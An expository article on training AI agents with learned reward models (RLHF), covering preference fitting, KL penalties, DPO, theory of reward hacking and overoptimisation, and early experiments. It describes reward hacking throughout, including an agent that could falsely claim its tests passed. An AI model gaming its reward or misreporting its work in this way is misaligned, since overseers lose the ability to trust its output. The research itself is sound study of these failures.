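# Aligning AI agents with learned reward models: the evidence from human feedback, and the extension to many interacting agents

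## How a learned reward trains an agent

Reward modelling is a method for training an AI agent when nobody can write down exactly what the agent should achieve. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score, and the agent is trained to earn a high score. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Here, "agent" means any system that takes actions to pursue an objective, such as moving a robot arm, writing text or calling a software tool.

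Reinforcement learning is older and more general. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a single number that rates the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward over a run of actions. For a language model, the prompt can be treated as the observation, the response as the action, and the network's probabilities over possible responses as the policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated each exchange as a complete episode with one prompt, one response and one reward when they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

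### Tasks without a reward function

All of this depends on someone supplying the reward. Games come with a score or a winner, which is one reason researchers like them, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and any simple version is likely to go wrong. If the reward were the share of the table that looks bare on camera, the robot could earn it by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

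*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how rewards for intermediate steps create further opportunities for reward hacking. Designers add these rewards because success is often so rare early in training that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. But the rewards go to behaviour that usually accompanies success and may be worthless by itself.

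One way round the problem is for people to demonstrate the task, but they can't easily show how to move a many-jointed body unlike their own. Another is for a person to watch the agent and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, covering less than 1% of its interactions with its environment, and trained a model on those judgements to score the rest.

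### Collecting comparisons

Labellers usually say which of two behaviours is better rather than scoring each one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips. Contractors could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

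Language models normally go through a preliminary stage. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. Supervised learning on about 13,000 training prompts, including these examples, produced a starting policy that already behaved roughly like an assistant. Labellers then compared responses to about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses at once, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. They had not written most of the prompts, so they also had to guess what the customer wanted.

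### Fitting the reward model

The reward model for a language task is itself a language model, with its last layer changed so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of a prediction of the next word. To train it on comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the assumption that the chance of preferring one behaviour to another depends only on the difference of their rewards, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. For responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$:

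$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. When two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. For a video clip, the reward in the formula is the sum of the rewards at every moment of the clip.

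Fitting means adjusting the network until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the resulting loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one comparison, with $r_w$ the score of the response that the labeller preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other, it is

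$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Some values show how it works.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the labeller chose A | Loss if the labeller chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

A confident prediction adds little to the loss when it is right and a lot when it is wrong. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. A larger gap would reduce the loss on those 73 choices by less than it would increase the loss on the other 27. The fitted gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer A, not how much better A is. It can be large for a trivial flaw that everybody spots and almost zero for a serious one that half the labellers miss.

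Reward scores also have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula only approximates how people judge. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

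### Optimising the policy under a penalty

Once the reward model is trained, ordinary reinforcement learning can use it to train the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs no new human labels, so Ouyang and colleagues could run it on 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

The policy does not train on the score alone. The standard objective subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

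$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ writes to it, $r$ the learned reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy. Both averages are over prompts and the trained policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain response 2% of the time and the trained policy writes it 20% of the time. The ratio is ten and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising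 news articles, the penalty reduces that response's reward by 0.23.

Training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point because the reward model learned from responses that resembled the starting policy's, and its scores become less trustworthy the further the policy drifts from them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for the penalty, which is that without it the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied. In their experiments on writing style, labellers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

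The penalty restrains the policy less than it may seem to. Ziegler and colleagues show that the exact solution to the penalised problem is a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. People would split 73 to 27 over that pair, but this policy would hardly ever write the less popular response unless it had started out far more likely. Actual training stops well short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. It turns a modest statistical preference into a near-certain habit, and it amplifies a modest error in the reward model in the same way. Training past the point at which a higher score still means better behaviour is called overoptimisation.

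One remedy is to repeat the process as the policy changes. People compare the policy's new responses, the reward model is retrained on the enlarged data, and the policy resumes training. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure can be repeated this way, though most of their comparisons came from the early, supervised policies. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

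### The 2018 proposal

The method began as a way to train game players and simulated robots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made it the centre of a research programme on alignment. They asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends, and proposed separating learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. Christiano and colleagues had described their method in those terms a year earlier. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the separation lets engineers inspect the reward model by itself, and so find out whether an agent misbehaved because the reward was wrong or because the policy failed to earn the right one. Engineers can also switch to a better learning algorithm without having to learn the user's intentions again.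 The user judges only outcomes, and the algorithm works out how much each earlier action contributed to them, a problem called credit assignment.

The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue by analogy that this is possible, since most humans manage to learn what others want, and machine learning models have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also give a simple existence proof. If any behaviour counts as aligned, then some reward function rewards only aligned behaviour, and an agent that optimises it perfectly will be aligned. The proof is correct but, as they acknowledge, settles very little, because a real network must be able to represent such a function and learn it from a practical number of labels.

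The other assumption is that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do things that they could not do themselves. An analogy from computer science is that finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because someone who cannot answer the question cannot grade a bare "yes" either. Leike and colleagues reply that judging is again easier if the user also asks for an explanation, but this holds only if the user can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one. For work too complex for unaided people to judge, they suggest using agents trained on simpler tasks to help with the judging, which they call recursive reward modelling.

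They expected five challenges:

- The amount of feedback: an accurate reward model might need more labels than anyone can afford.
- The distribution of feedback: models predict well on inputs like their training data, and a learning agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has labelled.
- Reward hacking, either by exploiting a flaw in the reward model or by tampering with the feedback, code or hardware that produces the reward.
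- Unacceptable outcomes: a personal assistant must never send certain emails, even once while learning, so it has to learn about such mistakes without making them.
- The gap between reward and result: given a perfectly good reward, the policy may still fail to optimise it, for instance because it explored too little.

They thought the approach's greatest weakness was possibly that an agent could exploit flaws in the reward model, and they said success was not guaranteed.

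### More than one user, more than one agent

Leike and colleagues limited their aim to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They did not address whose preferences an agent should follow or how to trade one person's wishes against another's, because they argued that the method would work for any set of preferences given enough feedback.

In practice, RLHF soon crossed that boundary on the human side with InstructGPT, which had no single user. Its labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the 73% in the table above is a coincidence), and one reward model had to fit all their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at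 once. When users want different things, somebody has to decide what a single score should mean.

The best policy is well defined for one agent training against a fixed reward in a stable environment. But when several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are changing too. Theorists model this as a Markov game, in which agents act in sequence or at once and each has its own reward. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. It also doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the people concerned. The usual comparisons don't help much either, because a labeller who compares two responses from one assistant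 never sees what happens when that assistant deals with another.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that a result holds in every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but not that the assumptions themselves hold. For example, a theorem about learning from comparisons may assume that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that guarantees for the deep networks in common use were badly lacking.

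Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning on tasks that already had a reward, such as Atari games. They hid the reward from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons alone, and then measured how well it did on the hidden reward. With this set-up, a researcher can isolate the effect of changing the number of comparisons, or of replacing human judges with a program that always answers correctly. But it works only where a true reward exists, which is where reward modelling is least necessary. For other tasks people have to judge the result, and Ziegler and colleagues warn against relying on the same pool of labellers that trained the reward model. High marks from those labellers show that the policy fits their judgements, including their quirks, but don't establish whether those judgements capture what people care about.

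Studying systems in use covers real users and situations that no experimenter would have thought to set up. A single well-documented failure proves that that kind of failure can happen. Its cause is harder to identify, because developers often change the data, the reward model and the policy together. Its frequency is even harder to estimate, because outsiders mostly learn of failures that somebody noticed and reported.

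## What theory says about one agent and a learned reward

Theorists usually start by assuming that people have a true reward function in mind and choose between behaviours exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. They then ask what a learner could find out from unlimited comparisons. Even in this idealised case, the learner cannot determine some features of the true reward, though often these make no difference to what the agent should do.

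### What comparisons can identify

Language models are the simplest case. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine the reward only up to a separate unknown constant for each prompt. This ambiguity is harmless because the policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt.

For tasks with many steps, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards no amount of data can tell apart. People comparing complete runs cannot detect potential shaping, for example. This change assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$, the same number for all starting situations, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.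 A robot might then gain reward for approaching the table and lose it again for walking away. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a constant that is the same for every run, so the comparisons and the best policy stay the same.

Comparisons also do not determine the reward for situations the agent cannot reach in its training environment. This does no harm as long as the agent stays there. But if a robot trained in a bungalow moves to a house with stairs, its reward for going near the stairs depends on how the reward network happens to extrapolate. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the situations the agent can reach differ greatly between the two environments.

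The ambiguity can do harm even in the training environment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proves this for tasks that can end early. Suppose people compare equally long clips of an agent in a maze, and the true reward is −1 for each step until it finds the exit. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison, since both clips gain the same amount. But the agent now earns 1 per step, so its best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between clips of every length identify the reward of every possible step exactly.

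Errors in people's choices help a learner work out the reward. If people always picked the better behaviour, their choices would reveal only a ranking. A learner could discover that A is better than B and B better than C, but not whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C, and agents that act under uncertainty face such choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people make more errors when two rewards are close, so the learner can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on people judging each pair many times. Real labellers seldom judge a pair many times, and their errors probably don't fit the formula.

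Raters can also be inconsistent in a way that no reward function can represent. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both reward gaps are 1, and the formula predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. Suppose instead that 73% prefer C to A, perhaps because a different feature catches their attention in each pair. The best fit then gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is 73% to 27%. Pooling raters who disagree can produce the same cycle.

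The identifiability theorems also assume that the labeller sees the whole run. If the labeller sees only a final message claiming that a program passed its tests, they cannot tell whether the agent ran the tests or made the claim up, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot settle it. The learned reward may even be higher for making things up if that is less work or less likely to fail.

### How much data is enough

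With a limited number of comparisons, the learner must also deal with behaviour that it has hardly seen. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. This is roughly what a reward model computes if training changes only its last layer. With $n$ comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting gives weights $\hat\theta$ that are close to the true weights $\theta^*$:

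$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $C$ is a constant. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the error is measured only in the directions in which the compared responses differed. If no labeller saw two responses that differed in, say, how confident they sounded, the weight on confidence could be badly wrong and the bound would still hold.

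A policy that picks the highest-scoring response can exploit such gaps. A response that appeared in very few comparisons may get a high score by luck, and the policy then chooses it every time. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons, there is a problem with only four possible actions in which this policy's average reward is at least 0.1 lower than that of the best policy. In this example the shortfall, called regret, persists while the error on the data shrinks towards zero.

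Their remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that is still plausible given the data, rates each candidate policy by the plausible weights least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best rating. Its regret then satisfies

$$\text{regret}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{*}-v)\big\rVert$$

where $\bar\phi_{*}$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and $v$ a reference point, for instance the commonest features in the data. (The exact version adds a small term that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible.) The second factor measures coverage, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour about which the learner must draw conclusions. It is large if the best policy differs from the reference point in ways that the comparisons rarely tested.

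Researchers call this single-policy coverage because only the best policy appears in the coverage term. The data can include almost nothing about bad policies, because a pessimistic learner avoids policies whose value is uncertain given the data. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same bound holds when the learned policy is compared with any policy they do cover. Learning with several agents requires a stronger condition, called unilateral coverage.

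Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and it contains a factor of about 150 if rewards can be as large as 5. When one option has a much higher reward than the other, almost everyone chooses it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

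This kind of pessimism isn't directly practical for a neural network, because nobody can list all the networks that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses represented in the data. Their analysis also supports splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues do. This method finds a good policy, although fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of large data sets.

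### The penalised optimum and direct preference optimisation

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used and which takes only a few lines to derive. For a prompt $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

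$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

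The middle equation is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, credit Rafailov and colleagues (2023) with the observation that one can read it backwards, as a reward implied by a policy. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from another. It is another instance of the per-prompt constant that comparisons cannot identify. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression with no reward model in it:

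$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $w$ and $l$ again mark the preferred and rejected responses. Training on this loss makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely than under the starting policy.

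With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy, so DPO amplifies modest preferences just as strongly. With limited data, the loss constrains only the responses that labellers compared, so the coverage problem remains. DPO also lacks a separate reward model that engineers could inspect or use to score the policy's responses to unlabelled prompts.

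*REBEL* keeps the reward model but uses the same cancellation. In each round, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores pairs of them, and a squared-error fit matches the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues prove that, if each fit is accurate, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the collected data cover.

### A small average error and a bad policy

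The formula for the optimum also shows how a reward model with a tiny average error can ruin a policy. Suppose the starting policy gives one bad response with probability 0.0001. That response has a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it 10. Every other response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The average error over the starting policy's responses is 0.0001 × 11, or about 0.001. A check on 1,000 sampled responses would miss the bad response nine times in ten.

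The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{10/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | $e^{10/\beta}$ | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.998% | 10.0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 69% | 6.9 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.15 | −0.015 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.012 | −0.001 |

At a penalty weight of 1, for example, the bad response has a relative weight of 0.0001 × 22,026 = 2.2, and all other responses together have 0.9999, so the policy gives the bad response with probability 2.2/3.2, or 69%. A modest change in the penalty is therefore enough to turn a policy that rarely misbehaves into one that usually does.

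No fixed penalty weight removes the problem if learned rewards can be arbitrarily large. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the bad response, and let its learned reward be $2\beta\log(1/p)$. Its relative weight under the optimal policy is then $1/p$, which is very large for small $p$. The average error is only about $2\beta p\log(1/p)$, which goes to zero as $p$ does. With $\beta=2$ and a one-in-a-million bad response, the average error is below 0.0001, but the optimal policy almost always gives the bad response.

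Limiting the range of the learned reward does guarantee a limit on the average error. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of any response by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, so its average error is at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times the starting policy's. In the table's example with $\beta=2$, this limit is 0.16, almost exactly the policy's actual error. However, the penalty holds back good and bad responses alike. A response that started with a probability of 0.0001 and truly deserved a reward of 10 would also end up at 1.5%. *GARDO* (2025), on reinforcement learning for image generators, adds that reward hacking arises only where the learned reward puts two outputs in the wrong order, so the penalty has no such flaw to guard against where the order is right.

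### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, cannot be hacked. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. It may score two lists equally when one is truly better, but it never scores the worse list higher.

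That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, a small change in the frequencies can raise one and lower the other. It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. But if the agent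 has only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Language models sample their words at random, so the negative result applies to them. Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", and recommend validating a policy before deploying it. But their definition is very strict, as they admit. A proxy counts as hackable if even one change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that change. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to stop climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy gives no credit for that.

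*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a definition of hacking closer to what developers worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. Even a very high correlation doesn't rule this out. In a variant of the example above, half of the ordinary responses are worth 1, half are worth −1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. The correlation between learned and true reward is then about 0.99, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the bad response. Even with a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy gives it 59% of the time and has an average true reward of −0.27, compared with roughly zero at the start.

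Newer work uses this definition or tries to make the penalty more selective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising its repaired rewards cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true one. This resembles the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, and it can protect the agent only from errors that the set contains. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn. It proposes a penalty based on the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's responses, to steer training towards responses that the reward model scores accurately.

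### Accuracy and the speed of training

The theory above concerns where optimisation ends up, but actual training stops earlier, and a reward model can work poorly simply because the policy learns from it too slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If a model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the gradient is almost zero and the policy learns slowly.

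Reward variance is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. Because the variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to give, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

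To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgement. After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the comparison deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. Less accurate models lost their lead in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters more if, instead of training this way, developers generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. A perfectly accurate reward model is then always the best choice.

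Errors in a reward model can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that is much more likely to give a mediocre response than an excellent one. Gradient training strengthens a response in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The mediocre response therefore gains probability first, leaving less for the excellent one, and training can stall at that point for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score prevents this stall.

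The same effect appeared with a verifiable reward, which is computed by a check instead of a model of human judgement. When Shang and colleagues gave half the reward for meeting one of two formatting rules, a small language model sometimes learned only the easier rule. Rewarding it only for meeting both rules could then teach it both. Shang and colleagues also adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than the original, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so there is still no dependable way to choose a reward model without running the training.

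In Shang and colleagues' analysis, the bad response in the example also has little influence at the start of training. The initial push towards a response is its probability times its advantage, which for the bad response is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. A response with a probability of 10% and an advantage of 1 gets a push of 0.1, a hundred times stronger. They prove that if the misjudged responses are rare enough in total, training on the flawed reward gives nearly the same policy as training on the true one for a limited time. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, a simple kind of policy and no KL penalty. It also requires the misjudged responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so for any given rarity the guarantee eventually stops holding.

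## Experiments in which learned rewards worked

The theorems show that a learned reward can fail badly, but not how often it does. In the experiments that made reward modelling a general method, agents trained on a learned reward usually did better than the alternatives researchers compared them with. The researchers also took care to keep the reward model reliable, by collecting new comparisons during training or limiting how far the policy could drift.

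### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid each task's own reward from the agent. In some simulators an episode ends as soon as the robot falls over, and an agent can learn something about the task from that alone. The researchers removed these endings so that the agent had only the comparisons to learn from.

The researchers trained agents on each task with three sources of reward: the true reward, a reward model trained on people's comparisons, and a reward model trained on comparisons by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually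 leads to success. Each human comparison was typically 50% to 100% as useful as one from the program. On one task, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the program's, because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on the program's comparisons came close to the true-reward agents in *Pong*, but in *Breakout* they improved a lot without catching up. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. In *Q\*bert*, the human-trained agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, the human-trained agent beat the agent trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. An agent exploring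 at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns the true reward, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The results from human comparisons are less certain than the others because they come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers made the comparisons and judged the result themselves, and they published a video of it.

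It was important to keep collecting new comparisons during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

### Summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to Reddit posts, whose writers often add a one-line summary. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries and trained language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%.

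Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. With length controlled for, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before. Length explained about a third of the model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

Both kinds of model started from the same imitation training, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding human feedback. But that feedback took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford a baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries. Their experiment therefore shows that adding comparisons to ordinary demonstrations helps a lot, but it doesn't show that labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

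The researchers also tested the reward model by itself. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time.

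The policy summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained for that purpose, even though it had no training on news summaries. Its summaries were also about half as long.

### InstructGPT

In the best-known InstructGPT result, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. However, GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so it was a weak baseline.

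In a stricter test, Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model they had trained only on the human-written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. As with the summaries, InstructGPT required additional human work to produce the rankings that trained its reward model.

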